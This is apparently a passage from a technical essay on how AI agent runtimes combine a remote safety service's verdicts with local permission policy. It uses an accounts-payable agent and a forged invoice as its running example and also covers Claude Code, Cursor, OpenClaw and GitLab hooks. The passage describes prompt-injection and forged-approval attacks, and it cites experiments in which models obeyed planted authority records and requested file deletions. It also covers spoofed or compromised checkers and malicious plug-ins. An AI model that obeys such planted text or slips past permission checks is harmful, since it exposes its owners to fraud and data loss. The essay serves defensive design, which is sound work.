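Linux has always allowed some grants. From the start, the framework made an exception for capabilities, which split the administrator's power into separate privileges. In 2008 developers wanted to give containers, which are isolated groups of programs, access to specific devices. Corbet (2008) reports in *The return of authoritative hooks* that they tried several places for this feature and ended up with separate hooks next to the restrictive ones. The grants had their own place in the kernel's code, where people could review them as grants.

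The best argument for authoritative hooks came from Nakryiko (2023), who proposed them for BPF, a facility that runs small programs inside the kernel and normally requires a special privilege. Nakryiko wanted to leave every process without that privilege and let a policy grant exceptions to vetted programs. With restrictive hooks, an administrator must first grant the broad privilege and then restrict it. LWN's *Unprivileged BPF and authoritative security hooks* reports that the kernel developer Kees Cook was sympathetic and saw the hooks as finer-grained access control. Paul Moore, who maintains the framework, refused, saying that it "cannot unilaterally grant access", and by then Schaufler sided with him.

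Nakryiko's point applies to agents. If a service can only restrict, its judgement matters only for calls that local policy already allows. The company would have to allow all emails to listed contacts and rely on the service to catch the bad ones. If someone disconnected the service, all of those emails would still be allowed. A marked "ask" avoids this because the default stays strict and the owner has chosen which calls the service may release.

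### How current products combine answers

When several hooks return answers, Claude Code ranks them in nearly the same order as the table. Its *Hooks reference* puts deny first, then defer, ask, and allow, where "defer" pauses an unattended run so that someone can resume the call later. In Claude Code's developer kit, hooks run in parallel and finish in no fixed order, but this doesn't affect the final verdict because the strictest answer wins.

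A hook's allow goes beyond what the stricter-answer rule would permit, because it skips the prompt the user would otherwise get, except for a few actions that always need approval. Claude Code still evaluates the owner's written deny and ask rules, so the allow can't override them. An owner who passes a service's verdict straight through a hook therefore gets the looser variant for nearly every call without a written rule. The marking is also reversed, since the owner has to write an ask rule for each prompt that should stay.

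The hook can easily apply the stricter rule instead by passing on the service's "deny" and "ask" but returning nothing for "allow", which leaves the call to the usual permission checks. It can return "allow" for calls that the owner has marked.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, was stricter about allows in 2026. *Hooks return ALLOW but MCP tool still requires manual approval* (2026), a thread on Cursor's forum, describes a user's report in March that the editor still asked for approval after a hook had allowed a call. Cursor's staff replied that hooks could only deny, and suggested adding trusted tools to the editor's own allowlist. That is reasonable, because the permission then comes from a setting that the user controls. But staff added that Cursor didn't enforce "ask" for shell commands either. A command could therefore run without the approval a hook had asked for, which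 breaks the stricter-answer rule and is more dangerous than an unnecessary prompt.

In *Support authoritative allow, deny, and ask verdicts from hooks*, a post on the same forum, ragnoroct asks Cursor to let hooks override its stored permissions so that a project can define real policy. Staff replied that only deny worked at that point and that they had an open bug ticket, so the behaviour may have changed since. Another user warned that Cursor treats an empty reply from a hook as an allow. That default does little harm while an allow has no effect, but it would become risky once Cursor honours allows, because a hook with nothing to report would then approve the call.

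GitLab's *Agent tool governance* covers a test feature of GitLab, a software development platform. Administrators set each tool to Always Allow, Always Ask or Always Deny, and a project's rule must be at least as strict as its group's. Both layers belong to the same organisation, so this requirement is useful even where no outside company is involved. GitLab's documentation includes a table of defaults that requires approval for tools that write or delete, but it also states that a tool with no rule at any level defaults to Always Allow. These statements are hard to reconcile, so an administrator should set a mode for every tool that matters.

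OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on its owner's computers, offers both versions. Its *Exec approvals* defines the effective policy as the stricter of the requested settings and those stored on the machine where the command will run. A setting on an individual call can make approval stricter but not looser. In "auto" mode, commands on the owner's allowlist run directly, and an automatic reviewer handles the rest before a person gets involved. An owner who selects that mode marks every command outside the allowlist at once, which is a much broader grant than marking one kind of email.

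According to ai-tool-guard's *External Backends*, the code library uses the same numbers as the proof, with deny as 2, a request for approval as 1 and allow as 0. It queries the external service first, then always runs the owner's rules, which can only make the result stricter. This gives the right answer, but it sends the service the details of calls that local rules will refuse anyway.

The library's default is riskier. According to ai-tool-guard's *Policy Engine*, a call that matches no rule gets the verdict "allow" if no service is connected. If a service is connected, the call gets that service's verdict, so a remote allow is enough to run it, which is the same gap as in XACML.

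The documentation recommends either a ready-made set of rules or a catch-all deny rule. The strictest matching rule applies regardless of its priority, so a catch-all that denies every tool would also deny tools the owner has explicitly allowed. To work as a default, the catch-all needs a condition that exempts those tools.

### When the service rewrites the call

Some services return a changed call along with their verdict. For example, a service might mask a card number in an email or redirect a file to a safer folder. This violates the proof's assumption that both answers concern the same call.

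Suppose the accounts agent requests a payment of 900 euros to a registered supplier. Local policy allows it, and the service returns "allow" with a different account number. If the runtime executes the returned request, the money goes to the account the service supplied. The stricter-answer rule combined the two allows correctly, but local policy had allowed a different payment.

The runtime should treat a rewritten call as a new call and check it against local policy again. If *a* is the original call and *a′* is the rewritten one, the result is max(L(*a′*), R), and L(*a*) no longer counts. Claude Code does this for its permission rules, which it evaluates against the input the hook returns rather than the input the model wrote.

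Other checkers have the same problem. In the gateway that Posta describes, outside checkers run in a chain, and each one receives the call as changed by those before it. An earlier checker never examines later changes, so the call it judged may since have changed. Checkers that rewrite calls should therefore run before those that only judge them.

Repeating every check after every change could go on forever if a checker keeps rewriting the call. Claude Code's auto mode prevents this. If a hook changes a call after the classifier has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the call, and the model may then submit the changed version for a fresh review. The hook runs once more and can still deny the call or send it to a person, but Claude Code discards further rewrites, so the call that runs is the one the classifier reviewed.

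A person's approval needs the same protection. OpenClaw ties each approval on a connected machine to the exact command, its working folder and other details, and rejects the run if any of them change afterwards. It also tries to detect changes to a script file that the command would run. If it can't identify exactly one such file, it doesn't create the approval.

Rechecking against local policy isn't enough by itself. A service could change the payment so that it settles another registered supplier's unpaid invoice. Every local rule would allow that payment, even though nobody had asked for it. The owner should list the fields that a service may change. For the accounts agent, that list could include the text of an email, but not the recipient, account number or amount. If the service changes anything else, the runtime can treat its answer as a deny.

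### When the service wrongly refuses

Under the stricter-answer rule, a remote deny blocks an action even when local policy allows it. Most wrong denials will be accidental. For example, the agent might write to a supplier to confirm the supplier's own account number, and the service might block the email because it contains bank details.

A hostile or compromised service could also refuse actions on purpose. It can't make the agent pay a forger, but it can hold up payments to a chosen supplier or block an email that warns of fraud. GitLab notes that an agent may try another approach after a user rejects its call, and the same could happen after a remote deny. A service could therefore refuse some permitted actions to push the agent towards others. Local policy limits the damage, since each alternative has to pass it too.

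The model should never be able to override a deny, because an attacker could plant text instructing it to. Someone with authority over the resource should decide instead. In the example, the accounts manager can read the exact email, confirm that the account number is the supplier's own, and approve it. The manager can also send the email personally, which is the simplest override and needs no software.

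When the company builds an override into the runtime, it should replace only the service's answer. The runtime can treat the disputed deny as an "ask", so the result is max(L, 1), and then refer the call to the manager. If L is deny, the result is still deny, so the override doesn't bypass the company's own rules. OpenClaw's emergency command similarly skips approvals only when both the requested settings and the machine's own settings already permit that. Otherwise, the stricter settings apply.

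The approval should cover one exact call and expire soon, and the log should record who gave it and why. If the email's text changes afterwards, the manager has to review it again.

When false alarms recur, changing the policy is better than making repeated exceptions. With ai-tool-guard, the only way to relax a denial from the external service is to update that service's own policy. This works well when the organisation writes the policy, because one reviewed change fixes every similar call. A customer of an outside detector may only be able to switch off a whole category of detection, which could let through far more than one harmless email. In that case, overriding single calls is safer until the vendor fixes the fault.

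If the company suspects that the service is compromised, an administrator should disconnect it, and the agent's users shouldn't be able to. Claude Code supports this by keeping hooks from an organisation's central settings running even if a user turns hooks off in their own settings. Before disconnecting the service, the administrator should change every marked "ask" back to an ordinary one, so that only a person can release those calls.

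## How an attacker can obtain a false allow

A false allow is an approval for a harmful tool call, whether or not the safety service gave it. An attacker can get a working service to approve a harmful call, plant a claim that somebody has already approved the call, or change which service the runtime queries. An attacker can also impersonate the service or break into the company that runs it.

Any of these routes could send the 4,800 euros to the forger if the accounts agent's runtime pays on every apparent approval. If the runtime treats the allow only as advice, the payment fails each time because the account isn't on the supplier register. Some routes still do other damage, particularly when they bring an attacker's code onto the company's machines.

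### The service misjudges the call

In the simplest attack, the service works normally but can allow the forger's payment because the account number and amount look ordinary. This attack exploits the false assumption that a harmful call will look harmful to the service.

The log of such a call looks normal because it records a genuine answer from the right service about the right payment. Staff would find the problem only by comparing the account with the register or tracing where the account number came from. The runtime should therefore log which documents the model read before each payment request.

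Sending the service the whole invoice might help it detect the grey line. But if the detector is itself a language model, the line may influence its verdict too.

Mellafe Zuvic tested a very similar fraud on a replica of a payment agent with mock payments. Two inexpensive models, GLM-4.5 Air and GPT-4o mini, received a subtle imitation of business email fraud, and both tried to make the unauthorised payout in all ten trials. ScopeGate refused every attempt because the account wasn't on the owner's list. In another test, an attacking model received ScopeGate's reason for each refusal and could adjust its next attempt. It made 29 unauthorised attempts in 40 rounds, and none succeeded. The tests were small, but they used the same kind of check that stops the invoice.

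ClawHub, a public marketplace for OpenClaw agent add-ons called skills, already treats a remote allow as permission. It sends each new skill to the malware scanner VirusTotal and, according to OpenClaw, automatically approves the skill if the scan returns "benign". The Hacker News (2026) reports that ClawHub rescans active skills daily, and that the maintainers call the scanning "not a silver bullet" because a well-hidden prompt injection may go undetected. Automatic approval may be reasonable for a marketplace with too many uploads for people to review, but a company that installs a skill still has to decide for itself what that skill may do.

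If the service's allow is only advice, local policy stops the payment to the forger. But the service's mistakes still matter for calls on the "open to advice" list, such as an email that reveals another supplier's prices.

### Planted text claims that someone has already approved

Suppose the grey line adds that the finance director approved the new account this morning. The model cannot verify this, but it may still skip a checking tool it was supposed to call, or copy the claim into the payment request, where poorly written software might accept it as an approval. The mistake in both cases is to assume that a statement of approval comes from the person it names.

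In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested how models respond to forged claims of authority. The main experiment used ten hosted models (five from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic). Each model had a tool for deleting files and a system prompt that didn't prohibit deletion. Leong inserted a forged record that claimed authority and called for a deletion into the conversation, as though it came from the agent's memory. The test software logged each deletion request without carrying it out.

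When not told to examine the record, the models requested a deletion in 704 of 1,500 trials. GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

Leong then told the models to analyse the record before acting. Deletion requests fell to 509 in 3,000 trials, but the result depended heavily on the instruction. GPT-4.1 mini requested a deletion in 6 of 150 trials when the instruction ended by asking for a report of the findings. It did so in all 150 trials when a longer version asked whether the claims seemed authentic or fabricated, then told it to proceed with the user's request.

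In 25 of the 509 cases, the model voiced doubt about the record but still requested the deletion. Two other language models made these judgements, and no person audited them. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 18 of the 25 responses and GPT-4.1 nano produced 7. Some were identical, so there were only 12 distinct responses. Far more often, a model that requested the deletion voiced no doubt that the judges recognised.

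In an earlier keyword count, GPT-4.1 mini appeared to detect the forgery in 98.7% of trials and request the deletion in 99.3%. When Leong repeated the test and kept the full responses, nearly all of them contained the keywords in denials, such as saying there was no sign of fabrication.

A model's expressions of doubt are also an unreliable warning. When told to look for suspicious claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials. An owner who blocked every call that came after the model expressed doubt would stop a lot of legitimate work.

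The models could be persuaded without forged authority. When a colleague casually asked for deletions and gave a plausible reason, with no claim of authority, all ten models requested them, each in 71 to 150 of 150 trials. A claim of permission made a clear difference when the system prompt allowed only reading. In a test with three models, the user asked for a deletion and a planted record claimed that the agent temporarily had extra permissions. The models requested the deletion in 53 of 150 trials, and GPT-4.1 mini accounted for 50 of those. An equally long explanation of why the deletion was useful led to no deletion requests. This test is the closest to a grey line containing a made-up approval from the director.

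Leong's broader figures vary with the definition of a harmful call. Across 29 models and 50 wordings, the average rate was 1.2% when only calls that named the protected folder counted. The rate rose to 12.9% when calls to delete any folder above the protected one also counted, and to 20.2% when any deletion counted. Leong set the narrowest definition before collecting the data and added the middle one afterwards. The middle definition is more useful to an owner, because deleting a folder would normally destroy the folders inside it too.

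#### Moving the check outside the model

Leong also tested enforcement outside the model in 1,350 sandbox trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One check admitted only records with a valid, current signature. Another required a permission token for each deletion. The runtime issued these tokens for a particular folder and never showed them to the model.

The signature check rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before they reached a model. In the remaining trials, the models made 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted folder, and the runtime refused them all. In 34 of these attempts, the path appeared to stay inside the folder but followed a link out of it. A simpler check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34. Leong treats these results as a test that the code works correctly, since the checks reject such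 requests by design. The results don't measure how well the system would withstand an attacker who adapts.

Enforcement did not help when the harmful request stayed within the limits. Files were deleted in 31 of 42 trials in which a validly signed record carried an attacker's request to delete files inside the permitted folder. The signature showed who had signed the record, but not whether anyone with authority wanted the files deleted. Only 120 of 150 legitimate, approved deletions went through, mainly because an output limit cut off some of Claude's calls. With a higher limit, the total rose to 144.

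The accounts agent has the same strength and weakness. A false claim about the finance director doesn't add the forger to the register, so the payment fails. But suppose the planted text asks the agent to pay a registered supplier's genuine 3,000-euro invoice that staff are disputing. Every local rule allows the payment, because the company has no rule about disputes.

Ordinary software can also accept a forged approval. NVD's *CVE-2026-28466*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a flaw in the OpenClaw gateway, which passes commands to connected machines. The gateway accepted internal approval fields that the caller had filled in, so someone with valid gateway credentials could bypass the approval check. Version 2026.2.14 fixed this. A US government assessment in GCVE's *CVE-2026-28466* (2026) recorded no exploitation as of 9 March.

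This route is visible in the logs if people record their approvals in a system the model can't write to. The payment request then contains a claim of approval, but the finance director's account has no matching entry. If the model skipped a checking tool, the log has a payment request but no verdict.

### Someone else chooses the service

A runtime finds its safety service through a setting, such as a web address or the name of a plug-in. If untrusted content can change that setting, an attacker can substitute a service that allows everything, while the owner still assumes the runtime is consulting the service they chose.

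Claude Code had a closely related flaw. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a settings file in a code repository could redirect the program's requests to an attacker's address. Claude Code sent requests there before asking the user whether to trust the repository, and they could include the key to the user's Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed this in January 2026. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes related vulnerabilities in which project files abused hooks and server connections. The redirected requests were meant for Anthropic's model, not a safety service, but a safety service's address would be just as exposed if it were stored in a file that outsiders can write.

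Plug-ins can create the same problem through a trusted name. VPN Central's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools* describes an investigation by the security firm Manifold. One of the 23, a security-review plug-in called "security-gate", carried OpenClaw's name but belonged to someone else. HEAL Security adds that it passed the marketplace's audit. Manifold reviewed all the plug-ins by hand and found no malicious code, so this wasn't a fake checker returning false verdicts. The researchers worried that an owner could later add harmful code by updating plug-ins people had already installed.

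An impostor did this to users of the email company Postmark in 2025. According to Postmark, which had nothing to do with the package, someone published "postmark-mcp" to let agents send email, released 15 versions to build trust, and then added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (ThaiCERT, 2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the harmful version to 17 September, so a run of clean releases may span only two days.

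Malicious add-ons are common enough that owners should plan for them. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious payloads in a historical copy of the ClawHub marketplace. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Koi Security's separate count of 341 malicious skills.

In the invoice example, the grey line can't redirect the runtime as long as the service's address is stored where the agent can't write. But suppose an employee installs a plug-in called "invoice-safety" that returns "allow" for the 4,800 euros. The supplier register would still block the payment. Someone reading the log could detect the switch only if each entry recorded which service answered and at what address, because entries containing only "allow" would look the same before and after.

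Treating a remote allow as advice doesn't stop a plug-in that causes harm directly. If the accounts agent used the fake Postmark package, local policy would approve an email to a supplier's listed contact, and the package would add the hidden recipient after the check. No verdict on the call could have prevented this, because the call was harmless when it was approved. Comparing logs could reveal the change, since the agent's log would show one recipient and the mail provider's would show two. Unit 42 points out that a malicious skill can also act through the agent's own authenticated sessions. The company therefore has to vet plug-ins before installing them and limit the credentials they can reach.

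### Someone impersonates the service or uses its credentials

An attacker might also impersonate the real service even when every setting is correct. The runtime then wrongly treats any reply from the right address, or with the right key, as genuine.

An attacker can also target the company's own account with the service. Someone who steals an administrator's login may be able to weaken the detection rules or switch the service to a mode that only keeps logs, even if they can't forge a verdict. The service itself would then return "allow" for a call it would previously have blocked.

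As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an attacker using a spoofed verdict service against an AI agent. The nearest documented parallel is the OpenClaw approval flaw, which let the caller forge an approval inside a command rather than an outside service's reply. The risk is still plausible because attackers already steal and reuse credentials for other security software.

The clearest recent example is the attack on Trivy, a widely used open-source vulnerability scanner. Its maker, Aqua Security, describes the attack in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). In late February, attackers extracted a privileged access token from the project's automated build system. The team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used their remaining access to publish malicious versions under Trivy's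 name.

If someone forged a verdict for the accounts agent, the company's log would contain an "allow" that the provider had no record of sending. Staff could discover this only by comparing both logs, so the contract should give the company access to the provider's records. A stolen administrator login would leave no mismatch between the verdicts in the two logs, but it would leave other evidence, such as an unfamiliar sign-in or an unexplained change of settings.

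Local policy stops the payment to the forger in either case. But the attacker can now release any call that needs only the service's approval, including every "ask" the owner has marked for automatic release. Signatures make impersonation harder, though Leong acknowledges they offer no protection once an attacker has the signing key.

### The provider is compromised

The attack on Trivy also shows that a security tool can itself become malicious. Attackers compromised the add-on that runs Trivy inside automated builds. Their code ran first, collected passwords and access keys, and sent them out. The genuine scan then ran as usual, so users saw the results they expected. The mistake is to assume that a reputable maker still controls its genuine product.

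Aqua contained the first wave in about three hours, but the attackers returned on 22 March and published more malicious versions. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned that customers who downloaded certain Trivy images between 19 and 23 March might have exposed their cloud credentials and other secrets. Aqua found no sign that the attack affected its commercial products, which it builds separately.

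In May, an attacker compromised a tool much closer to an agent's safety service. Developers use Guardrails AI's software library to check the inputs and outputs of language models. The company's advisory, OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), reports that an attacker published a malicious version of the library on 11 May. Researchers identified it within about two hours. The company told anyone who had installed that version to treat the machine as potentially compromised, and said it would invalidate all API keys for its Guardrails Hub and Snowglobe services. It found no evidence that the attacker had taken user data through its own systems. According to Gurucul, the attack began with the theft of an employee's access token for GitHub, where the company keeps its code. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) records that the malware stole credentials and tried to spread to other packages.

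Neither company reported a changed verdict, though someone with that much control over a checker could probably have changed one. The attackers wanted credentials, which may be worth more to them than one wrongly approved action.

A false allow from a compromised provider would come from the right address with a valid signature, so a single log entry would not be enough to detect it. A pattern across entries might be, such as a sudden drop in denials or the approval of a harmless test call that the service normally refuses. Network logs can help when malware runs on the company's own machines. For example, the Trivy malware sent stolen data to a web address that misspelled Aqua Security's name.

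The effect of a compromised checker on the accounts agent depends on where the checker runs. If it is an entirely remote service, the compromise exposes the data the company sends and makes the verdicts worthless, but the register still blocks the 4,800-euro payment. If it is a library inside the agent runtime, malicious code could steal the bank password, and the attacker could make the payment from another computer. That payment would involve no tool call, so neither the hook nor local policy could stop it.

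The company can reduce this danger by running the checker in a separate environment without access to the bank password, the mailbox or the policy files. It should also control when the checker's code changes. The Trivy attackers redirected 76 of the add-on's 77 version labels to malicious code, so a company could request the same version as before and receive different code. Aqua now advises users to specify the exact code revision by its cryptographic fingerprint, which an attacker can't redirect.

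## Connecting to the service: what to send, how to authenticate it and how to read its answer

Every check by an outside service sends some of the company's data to another organisation, and the service can often judge a call better with more data. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio sends the provider the conversation, earlier tool results, the proposed call and the identities of the agent and the user. If the accounts agent used this connection, those results would include the text of the invoices it had just read.

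A sample request in Microsoft's guide for developers shows how this context can help. A user asks an agent to email a customer, and an earlier lookup has returned the customer's address. The agent proposes an email to that address with a blind copy to a second one. A detector might not be able to identify the wrong recipient from the email's fields alone, but it can use the lookup result to determine that only one address came from the customer records.

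But the benefit depends on what the service does with the data. CrowdStrike's AIDR, for example, logs the conversation history but doesn't use it to reach a verdict. Microsoft warns that a provider may store data outside the customer's region, and leaves the customer to check that the provider's terms meet the customer's legal duties. The setup steps offer a single switch for sharing data, with no way to choose which fields are sent. A company should therefore ask which fields the provider analyses, where it keeps them and for how long.

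### Sending less

Arcjet's *Policy contract* describes a more selective arrangement for the company's service, which checks actions by applications and agents. The application's developer names each value that a policy may use and marks it SERVER or LOCAL. Arcjet receives SERVER values in full and keeps them as evidence for the decision. LOCAL values stay in the application's memory, where Arcjet's code checks them for sensitive information. Arcjet receives only the type and position of any sensitive information found, plus a digest (a fixed-length fingerprint of the text).

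This limits what the service can judge. Arcjet's prompt-injection detector runs on its servers and needs the original text, and a customer's written rules can't refer to a LOCAL value. In Arcjet's email example, the recipient and the incoming message go to the server while the body of the new email stays local. Keeping the body local wouldn't suit the accounts company, whose service has to read an email to detect another supplier's prices in it.

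A digest may also reveal the hidden text if that text has few possible values. Nobody can work backwards from a digest to a long email, but someone who suspects the text is one of 200 account numbers can compute all 200 digests and compare them with the one sent. The application can prevent this by mixing a secret random value into the text before computing the digest.

For an email to a supplier's contact, the company could send the service the recipient, the body, and the result of its own check that the recipient is on the supplier's list. It could replace account numbers with placeholders and leave out other suppliers' invoices. It should never send passwords or access keys, because the service doesn't need them to judge an email.

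The request must also identify whoever is responsible for the action. Arcjet doesn't verify this identity, and it tells developers to take it from the application's authenticated login data, never from the model or a tool argument. If the model supplied it, planted text could make a request look like the finance director's.

### Making sure the right service answers

The runtime should take the service's address from settings that only an administrator can change, so that an attacker can't substitute another service. In Copilot Studio, an administrator enters the address on a central admin page. The address is also part of the credential that lets the agent connect, so whoever changes the address has to update the credential too.

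Claude Code lets an owner list the web addresses that hooks may send requests to, and it blocks web hooks to any other address. It merges lists from different settings levels, so an administrator should check whether a project's own settings file could add an address. Another setting blocks hooks from users, projects and most plug-ins, which leaves mainly those the organisation manages centrally. A third setting limits which environment variables a hook may include in a request's headers. These variables often hold passwords, which a malicious hook could otherwise send out.

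If the service's address begins with "https", the connection is encrypted. The server must prove that it holds a valid certificate for the name in the address, and nobody in between can read the messages or change them unnoticed. This doesn't show that the administrator entered the right name, or that the provider's systems behind the server are sound. Some companies also run a proxy that decrypts outgoing traffic for inspection, and a compromised proxy could turn a deny into an allow. Encryption in transit also gives the company no lasting proof of what the service returned.

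The certificate authenticates the service to the agent, but the agent also has to authenticate itself to the service. An owner who has set up one check may assume that it covers both directions. Copilot Studio sends an access token with each request, and the provider checks the token to identify the customer. The token doesn't authenticate the reply. Someone who stole it could query the service in the company's name, perhaps to find out which wordings pass, but couldn't use it to forge a verdict.

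Authentication matters even when the checker runs on the same machine. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a broker, a program that receives tool requests from confined coding agents. Any program under the same user account can connect to it, so each agent signs its requests with its own key. The broker derives each agent's identifier from the agent's public key, which prevents one agent from using another's name.

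### Tying the verdict to one action

When a provider allows a call in Copilot Studio, its whole reply can be a single field, `blockAction`, set to false. This doesn't identify the call, which may be fine if the runtime waits on the same connection and acts immediately, because the connection pairs the reply with its request. But if the verdict passes through a queue, a cache or another program, the reply isn't enough, because an allow for one call looks the same as an allow for another.

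A digital signature can tie the verdict to a particular call. The service signs the verdict with a private key, and the runtime checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone changes a signed field, the check fails. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) proposes a signed record of this kind to let software that approves blockchain transactions verify a policy engine's decision without contacting the engine again.

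The table shows a sample verdict for an email to a supplier's listed contact. The runtime creates the one-time number at random and sends it with the request, and the service copies it into the verdict.

| Field | Sample value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | allow | Together with the signature, a changed answer |
| Action hash | 4be1…90c7 | Use of the allow for a different recipient or text |
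| Agent | accounts-agent-2 | Use of the allow by another agent |
| One-time number | 83d0…1f6a | A second use of the same allow |
| Expiry | 30 seconds after the check | Use of an allow that someone has held back |
| Policy version | 41 | Use of an allow based on rules the company no longer accepts |
| Signature | Made with the service's private key | Forgery of the verdict or a change to any field above |

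The action hash is *h* = SHA-256(C(tool name, arguments)). SHA-256 is a standard function for computing digests, and C is a canonical form, meaning a fixed way of writing the call so that the same call always produces the same text. The runtime then checks the verdict in this order:

1. Verify the signature with the public key in the administrator's settings, and ignore any key that the reply supplies.
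2. Check that the verdict names this agent.
3. Compute *h* again from the call that is about to run, and compare it with the hash in the verdict.
4. Check the expiry against the runtime's own clock, and check that the company still accepts the policy version.
5. Check that the runtime is still waiting for this one-time number, and mark the number as used.
6. Combine the verdict with local policy.

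Leong checks permission tokens in a similar order, starting with the cryptographic check and ending with the one-time number. The runtime can't rely on the other fields until it has verified the signature. If it checked the one-time number first, an attacker could use up a valid number by attaching it to a bad message.

In Leong's test of this last check, the runtime rejected all 452 attempts to use a token twice. Each attempt came immediately after the first use and within the same running program, so the test doesn't cover a restart. The broker in *Names Are Not Objects* handles restarts by writing each accepted number to disk before it accepts the request, and by refusing requests signed before it started. With the sample verdict, the runtime can keep its outstanding numbers in memory, because after a restart it isn't waiting for any of the old ones.

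The canonical form should be unambiguous. Suppose a tool call contains two "recipient" fields, and the service reads the first while the mail program reads the second. The hash would match, but the service would have evaluated a different email from the one sent. The runtime should refuse calls with duplicate fields and pass the tool the same parsed values that it hashed.

The company also needs the policy version for later investigations. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising agents and keeping evidence, copies fingerprints of the action and the policy into its receipt from the record made at decision time. If it computed the policy's fingerprint later from the current file, the receipt might refer to rules that didn't exist when the agent acted. For a vendor's classifier, the version may be only a release number, but the company can still use it to tell when the service's behaviour changed.

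### When the agent asks twice

A one-time number prevents the same verdict from being used twice, but it doesn't prevent a second request for the same action. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for agents' access rules, an owner can require a permit for one exact call in addition to the base policy's approval. Each call uses up its permit even if the tool fails, so a retry needs a new one. If the call makes a payment and the issuer doesn't know that it succeeded, the new permit may allow the same payment again.

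Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, tested how often agents request an equivalent action again after an unclear result, such as a tool timeout. The agents did so in 39.8% of 10,152 runs, and in 58% of those where the confirmation had been lost. A system that only tracked used tokens issued a new token every time.

Their remedy is to keep a permanent record of the user's original confirmation and how many times the agent may act on it. A retry also carries the same key as the first attempt, so the receiving system can recognise it and return the earlier result. With both measures, none of their tests produced a duplicate action. The key works only if the receiving system checks it, so for the accounts agent, the bank would have to recognise a repeated key, such as one based on the invoice number, and decline to pay again.

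The runtime also has to recognise when two requests mean the same thing. In a test with 324 pairs of equivalent calls, 13.9% initially went unrecognised, and rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9%. The same rules produced no false matches in another 324 pairs of calls with different effects.

### When the action changes after the check

Suppose the accounts agent is about to pay 900 euros to a registered supplier. The tool call names a payment file that contains the supplier's account number. The runtime and the service both check the file and allow the payment. Half a second later, planted text prompts another tool call that writes a forger's account number into the file. The payment tool then opens the file and pays the forger.

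Both checks were correct when they ran. Security engineers call the gap between a check and the action that relies on it "time of check to time of use". A hash of the file's name would still match, because the name hasn't changed. The runtime should instead read the account number and amount from the file, put them in the call, and have both checks use those values. Just before payment, it should compute the hash again from the exact request it's about to send to the bank.

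The facts behind an approval can also change while the call and its hash stay the same, so the runtime has to check the supplier register again just before it pays.

*ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) applies this approach to approvals that an agent obtains in advance. An approval service signs a short-lived pass for one exact action. Before the action runs, trusted software rebuilds the final request, compares it with the pass, and marks the pass as used. Wang argues that this gives the same result as a fresh decision, but only if the original approval was sound, the pass covers every fact that the decision depends on, and those facts are current. The record of used passes also has to be shared. If two regions keep separate records, someone can use a copied pass once in each.

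Wang timed 4,800 uploads to cloud storage. With 32 uploads running at once, 95% of the final checks took at most 9.8 milliseconds when the agent already had a pass, compared with 334 milliseconds when it had to request approval then. But the average time for the whole process rose from 0.48 to 2.01 seconds, because the agent prepared passes in batches and then waited. Early approval can shorten the last step when the agent would have to wait anyway, but it also leaves more time for something to change after the approval.

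Research on this gap in agents is thin. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only two papers on it. One found the problem in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action. The other, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), tested 66 user tasks and combined three defences: rewriting the prompt, monitoring for changes, and fusing tools to leave fewer gaps between steps. Together, they reduced the share of runs with this weakness from 12% to 8%. A payment needs stronger protection than that, and the runtime can provide it by fixing the values itself.

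### Reading the answer

The runtime should accept only the verdict values it expects and treat anything else as no answer. Code that blocks a call only when `blockAction` is true will allow the call when the field is missing. Microsoft's sample error reply for a request without a tool definition contains an error code and a message but no `blockAction`, so such code would treat the error as an allow.

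A reply can also contain a valid allow even though the service hasn't checked the call against any policy. If an application gives an action an invalid label, Arcjet can't match the action to a policy, so it returns ALLOW, and the field that normally reports a failed check is false. Newer versions of Arcjet's connectors raise an error early to prevent this. New rules in an Arcjet policy also start in a trial mode that records what they would have denied without blocking anything. Because the sample verdict includes a policy version, the runtime can reject an allow that doesn't name a policy the company has put into force.

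Some replies can do more than allow or deny a call. When Claude Code is about to ask for permission, a hook can answer for the user, and the same answer can add a permanent allow rule or change the session's permission mode. If an outside service answers that hook directly, it can loosen the rules for later calls that nobody has reviewed. A small program on the company's side can prevent this by copying only the verdict from the service's reply into a new reply for Claude Code.

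#### The reason text

Many services explain a denial in a sentence or two. This text comes from outside the trust boundary, and part of it may come from the attacker. In Microsoft's sample denial, the diagnostic details repeat the suspicious email address. If an attacker puts an instruction in the text that the service flags, even a trustworthy service may send that instruction back to the agent. Claude Code shows the reason for a deny to the model and the reason for an ask to a person, and it writes the reason for an allow only to a log.

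Withholding every reason from the model may lead it to repeat the same mistake or give up. Xu and colleagues tested recovery on 100 attacked tasks. Agents safely completed 9 tasks without structured feedback, 37 with it, and 55 when they also used the reason to plan again.

The company can keep much of this benefit by writing the explanations itself. Microsoft's format has an optional numeric reason code, so the runtime could turn a code for a disallowed recipient into a fixed sentence such as "This recipient isn't allowed." The model then gets useful feedback without reading the service's text. The full reason can go to a log, or to a person, clearly marked as outside text. *Names Are Not Objects* treats an agent's explanation of its own request similarly. Reviewers can read it, but the broker never uses it to authorise anything.

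### Macaroons and capability tokens

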